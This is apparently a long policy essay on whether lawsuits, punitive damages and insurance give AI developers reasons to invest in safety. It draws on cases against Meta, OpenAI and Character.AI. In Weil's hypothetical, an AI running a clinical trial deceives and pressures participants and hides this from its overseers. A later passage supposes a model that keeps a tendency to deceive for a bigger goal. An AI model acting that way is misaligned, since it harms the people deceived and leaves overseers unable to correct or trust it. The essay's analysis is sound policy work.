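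Frequent accidents make it easier to tell whether a precaution works. Hospitals see thousands of infections, so they and their insurers can find out fairly quickly. Chatbots have so many users that distressing conversations are common enough to show whether a precaution is working, though deaths are much rarer. Large AI accidents would be so rare that they would provide almost no feedback. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance a year of releasing a damaging worm, and better containment would halve that chance. If all five adopted it, the expected number of escapes would fall from one every ten years to one every twenty. If none did, there would still be a 36% chance of ten years without an escape. An executive who had skipped the precaution would then look prudent, and an insurer would have no claims from which to set a premium.

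**Clear causes.** A surgical sponge left inside a patient leaves little doubt about what went wrong. A suicide usually has several causes, even when chat logs show exactly what the chatbot wrote. The cause of a large accident could be obvious if a developer's own agents broke into another company, or impossible to establish if someone built a weapon with help from several models and then destroyed the computer they used.

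**Existing regulation.** Hospitals and aircraft makers already work under detailed safety rules, so the studies measure what liability adds to those rules. Frontier developers face far fewer rules, and even California's SB 53 doesn't say how safe a model must be before release. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning therefore implies that lawsuits could do more to improve safety in AI. But courts need a standard of reasonable care, and without regulations they may base it on what other developers do. Frakes and Jena's explanation for the weak effect of malpractice law would then apply to AI too, because a developer at least as careful as its competitors would have little to fear from lawsuits.

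**Rivalry between developers.** Patients rarely change hospitals because one takes an extra five minutes to check the equipment. But a chatbot developer may lose users to a competitor if it makes its product less flattering or turns away people who won't prove their age. Delaying a new frontier model could cost a developer much more. Suppose the better containment in the worm example, which prevents an expected $1 million of harm a year, also delays a release by a week, at a cost of $10 million in sales. Even a developer that expected to pay for every dollar of harm would not want the better containment. It would lose the full $10 million, while society would lose much less because most of those customers would buy from a rival.

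## Whether developers respond with safety work, paperwork or silence

A developer facing lawsuits can use safety work to reduce the number of injuries it has to pay for, or defensive spending to reduce how much it pays for each one. It will tend to choose whichever saves it more money.

### When defence is cheaper than safety

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of having to pay for an injury in a given year, and the average payment is $500 million. Its expected annual payment is $50 million. It can spend $8 million either on safety work that cuts the chance to 8%, or on records, warnings and lawyers that cut the average payment to $300 million.

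| | Chance of paying | Average payment | Expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | $500m | $50m |
| Safety work only | 8% | $500m | $40m |
| Defence only | 10% | $300m | $30m |
| Both | 8% | $300m | $24m |

Defence saves $20 million and safety work saves $10 million, so the developer starts with defence. Adding safety work would then save only another $6 million, less than its $8 million cost. If defence had not been available, the developer would have bought the safety work.

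If defence cut the average payment only to $420 million, it would save $8 million, and safety work would be the better buy. The better buy is whichever removes the larger percentage of the bill. Safety work removes 20%, while defence removes 40% in the table's example and 16% in this one. Doubling all the payments wouldn't change these percentages. With doubled payments, the developer in the table's example would still buy defence first, but safety work would then save a further $12 million and be worth buying too.

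A developer can save money by stopping its staff from writing warnings down, and it saves more when plaintiffs' lawyers put a much higher price on cases with damaging documents. An email in which managers ignore an engineer's warning can turn an accident into a case for punitive damages, so a lawyer on a contingency fee has good reason to look for one. Suppose cases with such a document settle for $700 million, cases without one settle for $300 million, and half the cases have one. The average settlement is then $500 million, and a developer that stopped its staff from writing warnings down would cut its average to $300 million. If the two kinds of case settled for $580 million and $420 million instead, the average would still be $500 million, but keeping staff quiet would cut it only to $420 million.

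Safety work also creates documents, because someone has to look for a danger before fixing it. If testing left a damaging document in every remaining case, the expected bill after the safety work would be 8% of $700 million, or $56 million, which is $6 million more than if the developer had not made its product safer. But evidence of careful testing can also defeat a negligence claim. If it let the developer win a quarter of the remaining cases, the bill would fall to $42 million, and the safety work would just pay for itself.

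### Choosing not to know

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (1997) described how liability discouraged chemical manufacturers from researching the dangers of their products. Someone who gets cancer decades after exposure to a chemical needs research linking the two before suing. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research but has the least reason to. If it does none, it can usually avoid liability, since victims and government scientists are unlikely to do the research themselves. If it does the research and finds a danger, plaintiffs can use the findings against it. Even an exemplary testing programme didn't reliably protect a manufacturer in court.

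In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) reported that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals on the market. Lawsuits were only part of the reason. Wagner argued that environmental law also failed to make companies assess the harm they might do, and imposed more regulation on those that did assess it.

Some ignorance about a product's risks is unavoidable. Researchers would need about six million rodents to show with 95% confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million. Similarly, an AI developer cannot prove that its model will never help anyone plan a killing. But it can test how the model answers 10,000 messages from people in distress, and a developer that doesn't run that test is choosing not to know how its model treats them.

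*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2024) argues that many companies have put off or reduced their liability by controlling research into whether their products cause harm. The argument is weaker when an injury follows quickly or has an obvious cause. It therefore fits the chatbot deaths poorly, because a family can read the conversations on the victim's phone without help from the developer's researchers. It fits slower harms better, such as emotional dependency or gradually worsening depression, because nobody could detect those without data on a large number of users, which the developer holds.

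### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

In October 2025, in a dispute over Meta's studies of teenagers, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia examined four internal documents dated November 2022 to July 2023 (*District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*). In two of them, researchers passed on advice from Meta's lawyers to remove parts of their research showing that the company knew how vulnerable teenagers were, because government investigators could use them. A third described the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk from lawsuits.

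Legal advice is normally confidential, except when a client seeks it to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Judge Williams found probable cause to apply this exception and ordered Meta to hand over the documents. She did not decide whether Meta had committed any misconduct. Meta said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

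Two California courts looked at the same documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the crime-fraud exception. Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, reported the federal decision, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes both decisions. The federal judge had sworn statements from Meta's employees and noted that versions of the research from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The Los Angeles court held that advice about the direction of future research, and about whether to publish it, stays confidential as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

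State attorneys general tried again to pierce Meta's privilege claims in the federal case and lost in June, although Meta had to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). In July the District of Columbia's appeals court left Williams's ruling in place because it did not "see an adequate basis for mandamus relief", as quoted in Mealey's *D.C. Panel Denies Mandamus Petition Concerning Crime-Fraud Exception* (2026). Courts grant this extraordinary remedy only for clear errors, so the appeals court did not necessarily agree with Williams. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) says the court found that any error was not "clear and indisputable".

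The Los Angeles ruling doesn't stop an AI developer from deciding, on a lawyer's advice, never to start a study, though the developer can't destroy an existing one once litigation has begun. Plaintiffs won't be able to read the lawyer's advice, but they can still tell a jury that the developer never did the research.

In its brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce defended such advice as routine, citing a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Some of this advice makes records more accurate, because it discourages engineers from presenting guesses as company conclusions. But an engineer with that training may also hesitate to report a real danger.

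The earliest of the four Meta documents was written weeks after judges grouped the federal suits over teenagers in October 2022. This timing makes the documents unusually direct evidence that lawsuits can lead a company to restrict safety research, but four documents from one company can't show how common this is.

### Paperwork that satisfies judges

A company with no records has little to show a jury, so it may create records that look good. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers did this after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination but gave little guidance on how to comply. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, complaint procedures and written policies, many of which did little to reduce discrimination. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues argued that such measures still came to count as signs of compliance, first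 inside companies and then in court.

In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) tested whether judges' deference to employers' policies affected who won. Deference meant that a judge took a policy as evidence of fairness without seriously checking whether it worked. Trained law students recorded how judges treated each employer's policies in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. In one New York case, an employee who alleged harassment by her supervisor had not used the company's complaint procedure, which required her to report the harassment to that same supervisor. The judge accepted that the procedure had flaws but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

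Each policy that a judge accepted in this way cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two thirds, other things being equal. For an employee with the sample's average chance of 43%, that would lower it to about 20%. Policies that judges had examined and found adequate cut the odds by about 70%, so a policy helped an employer almost as much when the judge had not examined it. Deference also became more common, appearing in 20% to 30% of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999.

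A judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned the policy only to justify the decision. Krieger and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but the link between policies and employer wins was just as strong in a group of cases where judges were not allowed to draw inferences against the employee. Either way, employers had an incentive to adopt policies, because anyone reading the opinions could see that companies with policies tended to win.

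Like employers, AI developers work under vague legal standards and have plenty of policies, committees and frameworks to point to. These may help developers less in court, because discrimination cases often depend on what an employer intended, and a written policy may seem more relevant to that than to whether a chatbot was safe. A jury hearing about a child's death may also be harder to impress. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which employers hired and promoted more women and minorities when they had specific targets and someone held them to account for meeting them. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a rule that a model can't be released if it fails a particular test, with someone outside the product team able to enforce it. A safety committee that can only give advice would look much the same on paper.

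### Hospitals that learn from being sued

Lawsuits can also reveal dangers a company didn't know about. In *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), the law professor Joanna Schwartz examined how hospitals use malpractice claims. Many people in medicine believed that fear of lawsuits made staff hide their mistakes, which kept hospitals from correcting them. Jotwell's review of the work summarizes this view as tort law deterring the prevention of error.

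Schwartz found that hospitals had become more open. Writing for UCLA, she reported that over 95% of the hospitals in her study used information from lawsuits in their patient safety work, and that their risk managers and safety staff overwhelmingly found it useful. She attributed the change partly to laws in many states that require hospitals to tell patients about errors and that keep internal discussions of errors confidential. Hospitals had also found that admitting mistakes and offering early settlements made litigation cheaper and less frequent.

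This evidence about what hospitals do with claims comes from the people whose job is to use them, and it doesn't show how many injuries that work prevented. But it fits the history of anaesthesia, where the profession studied old malpractice claims before setting its monitoring standards.

An AI developer could learn from claims much as hospitals have. It already has its users' conversations, but with hundreds of millions of users, it may not know which conversations ended in a death. A lawsuit identifies one, and the developer can then search for others like it. Other developers learn much less if the case settles in secret. Hospitals also became more open partly because the law protected their internal discussions, and AI developers can't generally count on that protection.

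### What AI developers changed

OpenAI and Character.AI have both changed their products since families began suing them, but other things were happening at the same time.

| Suits | Change | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia, October 2024; another suit in Texas, December 2024 | December 2024: Character.AI gives under-18s a separate, more restricted model | News coverage; an investigation by Texas |
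| Three more suits against Character.AI, September 2025 | November 2025: Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | A Federal Trade Commission inquiry; a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors; a new California law on companion chatbots |
| Raine, August 2025 | September 2025: OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | The same federal inquiry; a Senate hearing |
| Raine; seven more suits against OpenAI, November 2025 | January 2026: OpenAI starts predicting which users are under 18 | OpenAI had announced the plan in September; it also wanted to allow adult content |
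| The same eight suits, largely about GPT-4o | February 2026: OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Newer models; OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day |

The parental controls have the closest connection to a lawsuit. OpenAI announced them a week after the Raines sued and introduced them within five weeks. It had probably done some of the work already, but the suit seems to have affected at least the timing.

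The lawsuits' effect on GPT-4o, which plaintiffs say flattered users and fed their delusions, is less clear. OpenAI first withdrew the model on 7 August 2025, almost three weeks before the Raine suit, because GPT-5 was replacing it. Users who were attached to it complained, and within days this commercial pressure led OpenAI to restore it for paying customers. It stayed available for another six months, and the suits the families filed in that time may have contributed to its permanent withdrawal.

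Character.AI imposed its strictest limit on minors about a year after Garcia and some weeks before the settlement. It could have been responding to the suits, to the regulators or to both. Meta, which was not a defendant in the chatbot death suits, also announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025. Either the threat of lawsuits was deterring companies that families hadn't sued, or regulators and the press were pushing the whole industry in the same direction.

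No one has published a measurement of how these changes affect deaths or injuries. The closest evidence is a test OpenAI described in October 2025, in which mental health professionals compared answers from an updated GPT-5 and GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI ran the test itself and measured what the model wrote, not what happened to users afterwards. There is no comparable figure for the age checks and parental controls. Counting restricted accounts wouldn't show how many injuries the restrictions prevented, because teenagers can lie about their age or switch to another chatbot.

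Most of the changes also leave adults out. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that she had seen chatbots manipulate people of all ages. One of her clients, 31-year-old Jacob Irwin, repeatedly ended up in medical and mental health facilities after ChatGPT allegedly assured him that he had discovered a way to bend time. Parental controls would not have helped him. OpenAI told the Bureau that it had kept improving ChatGPT's training to recognise distress and calm conversations, which could help adults too.

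The chatbot lawsuits have therefore probably led developers to do some safety work, as expected from the model at the start. When families already have the chat logs, a developer can't reduce its payments much by keeping quiet, and features like parental controls are cheap. The incentives are worse for harms that only the developer can detect, such as slow damage to users' mental health and many of the dangers that frontier developers find in unreleased models. Evidence from Meta and the chemical industry suggests that lawsuits could lead a developer to investigate such harms less.

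### How safety documents become evidence

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. New York and Illinois will have similar requirements from January 2027. Only the state can enforce SB 53, but a private plaintiff can show a jury what a developer published.

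A safety evaluation can help either side in a lawsuit. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in 1,000 simulated conversations with suicidal users and finds 30 dangerous replies. It retrains the model, repeats the test, finds five dangerous replies and releases the product. Its lawyers can tell a jury that it cut dangerous replies by 83%, but the plaintiff's lawyer can say that it knowingly released a chatbot that would fail one suicidal user in 200, or 5,000 a week if a million such people used it. A competitor that never ran the test would have no such results to explain.

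Jurors may penalize a company for weighing the risks at all. In experiments published in 2000, Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a carmaker more severely if it had compared the cost of a safety feature with the lives the feature would save. Under the economic model of negligence, companies should make that comparison.

The state suits of October 2026 show how public statements can become evidence. Bernard and Hendrix report that the attorneys general accuse OpenAI of putting up a façade of safety, citing examples such as its non-profit origins and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. The attorneys general also cite whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have known its products were dangerous. Developers therefore have a reason to make fewer promises and record fewer warnings.

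But published tests also make it riskier for other developers not to test. Once several companies report how their chatbots respond to suicidal users, a plaintiff can argue that any reasonable company would check. Courts can even demand more than the industry's usual practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner liable for not having a working radio, although most tugboats didn't have one.

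It isn't known whether the suits have made developers test less candidly. OpenAI was still publishing embarrassing results in October 2026, including the finding about disabled monitoring that California's suit relies on. Developers have other reasons to test, such as finding out whether a model works and reassuring large customers. Any effect would probably show up first in details that outsiders would find hard to detect, such as vaguer frameworks, easier tests or more research passing through the legal department.

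### Standard documents

Kierans and colleagues think better documentation would make AI safer and also reduce careful developers' liability. They want the US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to include detailed templates, and they want developers to record how they looked for dangers and why they accepted particular risks. Their examples include aviation, where software makers must document each stage of development so that regulators can check it. They also cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers suggesting that thorough governance records lower nuclear operators' liability.

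A common template would help the honest tester. If every developer has to report its failure rate on the same test, a plaintiff can't single out one company for having measured it, and a developer with five failures in 1,000 will look better than a competitor with 50. The proposal to record the reasons for accepting a risk conflicts more with a developer's interests, because that record is the document a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to find. Kierans and colleagues want templates that prevent the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts behind formal compliance, which researchers found in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. Filling in a template doesn't prevent this unless someone checks whether the answers are true.

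Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, offer another proposal: courts should treat the safety features built into an AI system as evidence of how careful its makers were. That would reward engineering more than policy documents. But a judge who asked only whether a system had a content filter, and not how often it failed, would repeat the mistake that Krieger and colleagues found in discrimination cases.

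### Passing the cost on to customers

A developer can also respond to liability by raising its prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to one AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The developer decides how much to spend on safety and negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can then pay for more safety training before they compete for customers.

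In the basic version, only the businesses pay for accidents. The developer still spends something on safety, because businesses will pay more for a safer model, but it may spend too little, since it doesn't capture all the benefit to its customers. When Tsoy moves part of the existing liability to the developer, safety spending doesn't change. If the developer assumes $10 million of the agencies' expected accident costs, it charges them about $10 million more, and everyone's profits stay the same.

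Adding new liability does change safety spending, but it can go either way. In the model, spending rises and falls with the product of two quantities:

(highest price a customer would pay − unavoidable costs) × accident costs that safety training can reduce

Suppose these are $100 − $50 and $2, which multiply to 100. A new rule adds $1 of accident costs that training can reduce and $5 that it can't. The result rises to $45 × $3, or 135, and the companies spend more on safety. If the rule adds $20 of costs that training can't reduce instead of $5, the result falls to $30 × $3, or 90, and they spend less. Their product has become less profitable, so they sell less of it and gain less by making it safer.

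Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes the developer and its customers can bargain over the cost of accidents. That assumption suits business software better than a free chatbot, whose users don't negotiate a price. The model also leaves out lawyers and damaging documents. But it gives another reason to care what settlements are based on. If a careful developer has to pay as much as a careless one because its own tests show it knew about a risk, the payment is closer to an unavoidable cost than to one it can reduce by being careful.

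## Catastrophes too large for any defendant to pay for

A developer worth $500 billion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that size, perhaps because its model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay at most 0.1% of $500 billion, or $500 million a year. Even if every victim sued and won, the share of harm paid, r, would be only 0.05. A precaution that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year, but the developer would spend no more than $250 million a year on it.

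Steven Shavell analysed the problem of defendants who can't pay for all the harm they cause in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company in this position also has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller if the smaller one would still bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of ending in disaster, but one would cause $1 trillion of damage and the other, which is more profitable, would cause $5 trillion. Under strict liability the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release.

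A developer's incentives can get worse after a disaster. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment in a few years has little left to lose, and might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan fears that a frontier developer in that position would race even faster towards more powerful models.

### Charging the catastrophe to smaller cases

Weil thinks tort law can still deter such disasters if developers pay for the risk before one happens. He would make developers of dangerous models strictly liable and require them to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, he would let the jury add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe.

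In his example, an AI system is running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them into taking part, and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 people, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. That is an expected harm of $2 billion, so each participant gets $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

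The developer in the $10 trillion example leaves $9.5 billion of expected harm unpaid each year. Suppose its models also cause a smaller accident, one it can afford to pay for, every 20 years on average. For the developer to pay for the whole risk, punitive damages in each of those cases would have to be $9.5 billion × 20, or $190 billion, which it could just about afford.

But an award of $190 billion makes sense only if the precautions that prevent small accidents are equally good at preventing the catastrophe. In AXRP's 2024 interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said the award should depend on how closely preventing one is linked to preventing the other. Safety training, for example, might halve the number of small accidents but cut the catastrophic risk by only a twentieth, making it a tenth as effective against the catastrophe. Suppose it prevented $0.5 billion of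 expected catastrophic harm a year. If each small accident cost the developer $190 billion, the training would save it almost $4.8 billion a year, far more than the training was worth to the public. If the award were also a tenth as large, at $19 billion, the training would save the developer about $0.5 billion a year, matching the catastrophic harm it prevented.

Under the smaller award, the developer is not charged for $8.55 billion of the yearly risk. It therefore has much less reason to take precautions that help only against the catastrophe, unless juries reduce the award for developers that have taken them.

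Weil's rule would also make many near misses worth a lawyer's time, provided someone was hurt. With billions of dollars in punitive damages available, one modest injury would be enough to attract a good law firm.

### Whether courts could make these awards

A jury would have to estimate the chance of something that never happened, and experts disagree widely about the risks of AI. If the jury in the $10 trillion example put the yearly chance at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the full award would fall from $190 billion to $19 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate when they decide how strict to make a rule. They also have to make it earlier, whereas a jury has seen how the system failed. In the AXRP interview he added that juries' estimates needn't be accurate as long as they aren't biased, because a developer responds to the average award it expects.

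That last reply works only if the developer can pay the largest awards. If one jury in ten awarded $1.9 trillion and the rest awarded nothing, the average award would be the correct $190 billion. But the developer has only $500 billion, so it would pay $50 billion on average.

The law is a bigger obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, both much worse than ordinary carelessness. The Constitution's due process clause also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. The punitive award in the clinical trial example is 200 times the compensation. If courts allowed only nine times, the participants would share $90 million instead of $2 billion.

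AXRP's interviewer pointed out that courts had not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's much older proposal to base punitive damages on the chance of escaping liability. Weil agreed that courts were unlikely to follow his advice either and put more hope in legislation. A state legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness. He thinks a statute might also ease the constitutional problem by warning developers what they could owe. With that warning, the awards would not be an unfair surprise, but courts might still find them too large.

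Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. After the clinical trial, for example, a developer could train its model never to deceive patients, but leave in place its tendency to deceive people in pursuit of some bigger goal. If small accidents then happened once in 100 years instead of once in 20, the developer's expected punitive damages would fall by 80%, while the chance of a catastrophe stayed the same.

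Linking the award to precautions common to both dangers gives developers less reason to make superficial fixes. Juries could also raise the award as accidents became rarer, but if accidents happened less often than about once every 53 years, the full award would exceed the developer's $500 billion. In AXRP's interview, Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if developers don't expect small accidents before a large one, and that other policies would then be needed. He sees no strong reason to expect this, but says he doesn't know how many kinds of catastrophe would come without warning.

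### A lawyer's reasons to settle

Even if courts allowed these awards, plaintiffs' lawyers might settle for less than the claims are worth. Suppose a case involves $10 million of injuries and a $19 billion punitive damages claim that has a 20% chance of surviving trial and appeal. The punitive claim is worth $3.8 billion on average, and the developer offers $3 billion to settle. A lawyer on a one-third fee can have $1 billion now or a 20% chance of about $6.3 billion after years of work. Most lawyers would take the $1 billion. Their clients would probably agree, since they would share $2 billion for $10 million of injuries.

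With one such case every 20 years, the developer would expect to pay $150 million a year, instead of the $950 million a year that the punitive damages were supposed to cost it. Most of the shortfall comes from the weakness of the claim, because the plaintiffs' 20% chance of winning would cut the expected cost to $190 million a year even if every case went to trial. The lawyer's preference for a guaranteed payment accounts for the other $40 million.

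The settlement may do more damage to later cases. A victory on appeal would make the next claim much stronger, and the jury's estimate of the risk would help other courts and insurers. Settling gives up both benefits, but the lawyer wouldn't have been paid for either.

This is an inference from how lawyers are paid, since no court is known to have based punitive damages on a catastrophe that never happened. A clear statute would weaken the inference. If the chance of an award rose to 90%, the claim would be worth about $17 billion, and no sensible lawyer would accept $3 billion. A litigation funder with many such cases could also afford to risk losing any one of them. With so much at stake, a lawyer would also have reason to put far more work into the case, as in the earlier effort model, and that work should improve the odds of winning.

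### Tort law at the centre or in the gaps

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, and supplement that regulation afterwards. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. They point out that judges sometimes limit a company's liability because the total would be "enormous" or "indeterminate". Tort law also develops slowly, because cases can take years or even decades and most settle before a judge decides anything new.

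They also worry about developers that misjudge their own models. If five developers have equally dangerous models and each gets the danger slightly wrong, the one that underestimates it the most will be the keenest to release its model. The threat of a lawsuit won't stop it, because it doesn't expect an accident.

Weil proposes compulsory insurance to address this problem. An overconfident developer would have to persuade either a more cautious insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough money for it to insure itself. If it could do neither, it couldn't release the model. Weil agrees that courts may move too slowly, and wants legislatures to set the liability rules before the first big case.

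His main argument for putting tort law at the centre is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable models safe, so a regulator can't write rules that would do it. A developer that had to pay for the risk would have a reason to find out how. For the same reason, he rejects a suggestion to use the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model for AI. That law limited the liability of nuclear power companies and made them buy insurance up to the limit. He thinks a limit could make sense for nuclear plants, because regulators know how to make them safe, but that AI developers should be liable for even extreme losses.

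The two sides overlap. Van der Merwe and colleagues want to keep liability even under strong regulation, partly because an industry would find it harder to influence dozens of courts than one agency. Weil accepts that some dangers need regulation. For instance, if one company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, the leading developers may rush out their next models, and a person hurt by one of those has no claim against the company that started the rush.

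The disagreement is mostly about who can best judge what safety requires. If nobody knows how to make these models safe, that is a good argument against relying on detailed rules, but also a reason to doubt that juries and insurers could price the risk sensibly.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan, one of the three who argued for tort law as a gap-filler, defended negligence as the main liability rule for frontier AI in 2026. One of his arguments against strict liability is based on the judgment-proof problem. Under strict liability, a developer can't protect its assets by being careful if a disaster would bankrupt it anyway. Under negligence, it may keep everything if it can show it took reasonable care.

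In his example, a developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns show what each choice would cost.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm | Cost to developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
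| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer does best with the basic one. If the law instead requires only reasonable care, and courts accept the advanced programme as enough, the developer can pay $50 million for it and owe nothing after a disaster, so it switches from the basic programme. But if courts insisted on the comprehensive programme, the developer would go back to the basic one and risk bankruptcy, because that would cost it $60 million rather than $200 million.

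The comprehensive programme would be worthwhile for a developer with more than $30 billion under negligence, compared with more than $37.5 billion under strict liability. Negligence therefore has a limited advantage in this example, and the advantage would shrink further if juries tended to blame even careful developers after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan accepts that the problem remains severe under negligence.

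Weil has argued that negligence law can't hold a developer liable for the decision to release a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He would also let a jury find a developer negligent without further evidence of what it did wrong if its model had plainly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide.

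He doesn't think Weil's subsidies would solve the problem of lost benefits either. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses would train its model to refuse such questions, however large a subsidy it received. Only a subsidy for answering that kind of question would persuade the developer to allow it, and no government is likely to design thousands of subsidies that specific.

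Strict liability could also reward a developer for making harm harder to trace. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can keep records of who used it and how. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, the victims of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Negligence gives a developer the same reason to publish, but a jury might decide that publishing such a dangerous model was careless. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability has no equivalent check.

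Ramakrishnan has become less optimistic about tort law as a whole. In September 2024 he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet appeared. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were emerging. He now considers regulation urgent, because no liability rule can make a developer pay more than it has, and every liability rule gives it some reason not to look for evidence of harm.

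### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can make a company less careful because the insurer pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by inspecting customers, charging careless ones more or turning them away, and leaving customers to pay part of each loss. Insurance makes the public safer if these measures reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it.

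*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this reasoning to frontier AI. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, thinks insurers could help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers. He thinks they would help less with common failures, such as chatbots making things up, because customers already push developers to fix those.

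Insurers' money alone would do little about the largest disasters. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability cover. That much cover would increase the money available to victims of the developer in the $10 trillion example from $500 billion to $520 billion. A fair premium for a 0.1% chance of paying out $20 billion is $20 million a year, which is tiny compared with the $10 billion of expected harm.

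Trout concludes that inability to pay is not developers' main problem. He tests whether they could pay $20 billion, the most that insurers could cover. On 2025 figures, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but it was doubtful whether OpenAI and Anthropic could. Anthropic has since raised far more than $20 billion in its share offering. Trout's conclusion is consistent with Shavell's argument, which matters most for losses far above $20 billion.

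Trout worries more about other pressures. Developers are racing for a market they expect to be enormous, and each has too little reason to pay for safety research that would also help its rivals. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. An insurer that covered all the leading developers would gain from research that made any of them safer, and it would not be in the race itself.

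That kind of insurance did not exist when he wrote. In 2025, insurance brokers expected ordinary business policies to cover most of the small AI losses so far, though very few policies mentioned AI. When a policy is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the customer. But insurers were starting to exclude AI, and in November 2025 the trade press reported that Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, would soon introduce exclusions for generative AI. Almost all policies already excluded acts of war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout concluded that the economy was largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

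He therefore wants a law requiring the leading developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer, which its customers own. The law would stop a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Members of a mutual pay for each other's disasters, so each would have a reason to want the others inspected.

His case rests on economic theory and experience in other industries, but that experience is mixed. Insurers of company directors, for example, did almost nothing to monitor their customers. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers may be unable to price AI catastrophes. Even a mutual with $20 billion could pay for only 0.2% of a $10 trillion disaster, so the public would depend on the mutual's inspectors to prevent one.

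## Rules that would change what lawyers and developers gain

Judges and legislatures made many of the rules that reward lawyers for settling early and developers for not putting warnings in writing, so they can change them. Courts have already tried several other ways of paying and supervising lawyers, but most proposals aimed at AI developers are still bills.

### Setting the lawyer's fee in advance

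A class action lawyer takes a risk at the start of a case, but the judge sets the fee at the end, once the outcome is known. Hill (2015) argues in *Financing the Class* that this compensates lawyers poorly for that risk, so they favour suits that follow a government investigation over suits based on new claims. Most claims about AI safety are new, so by this argument lawyers would be less inclined to bring them.

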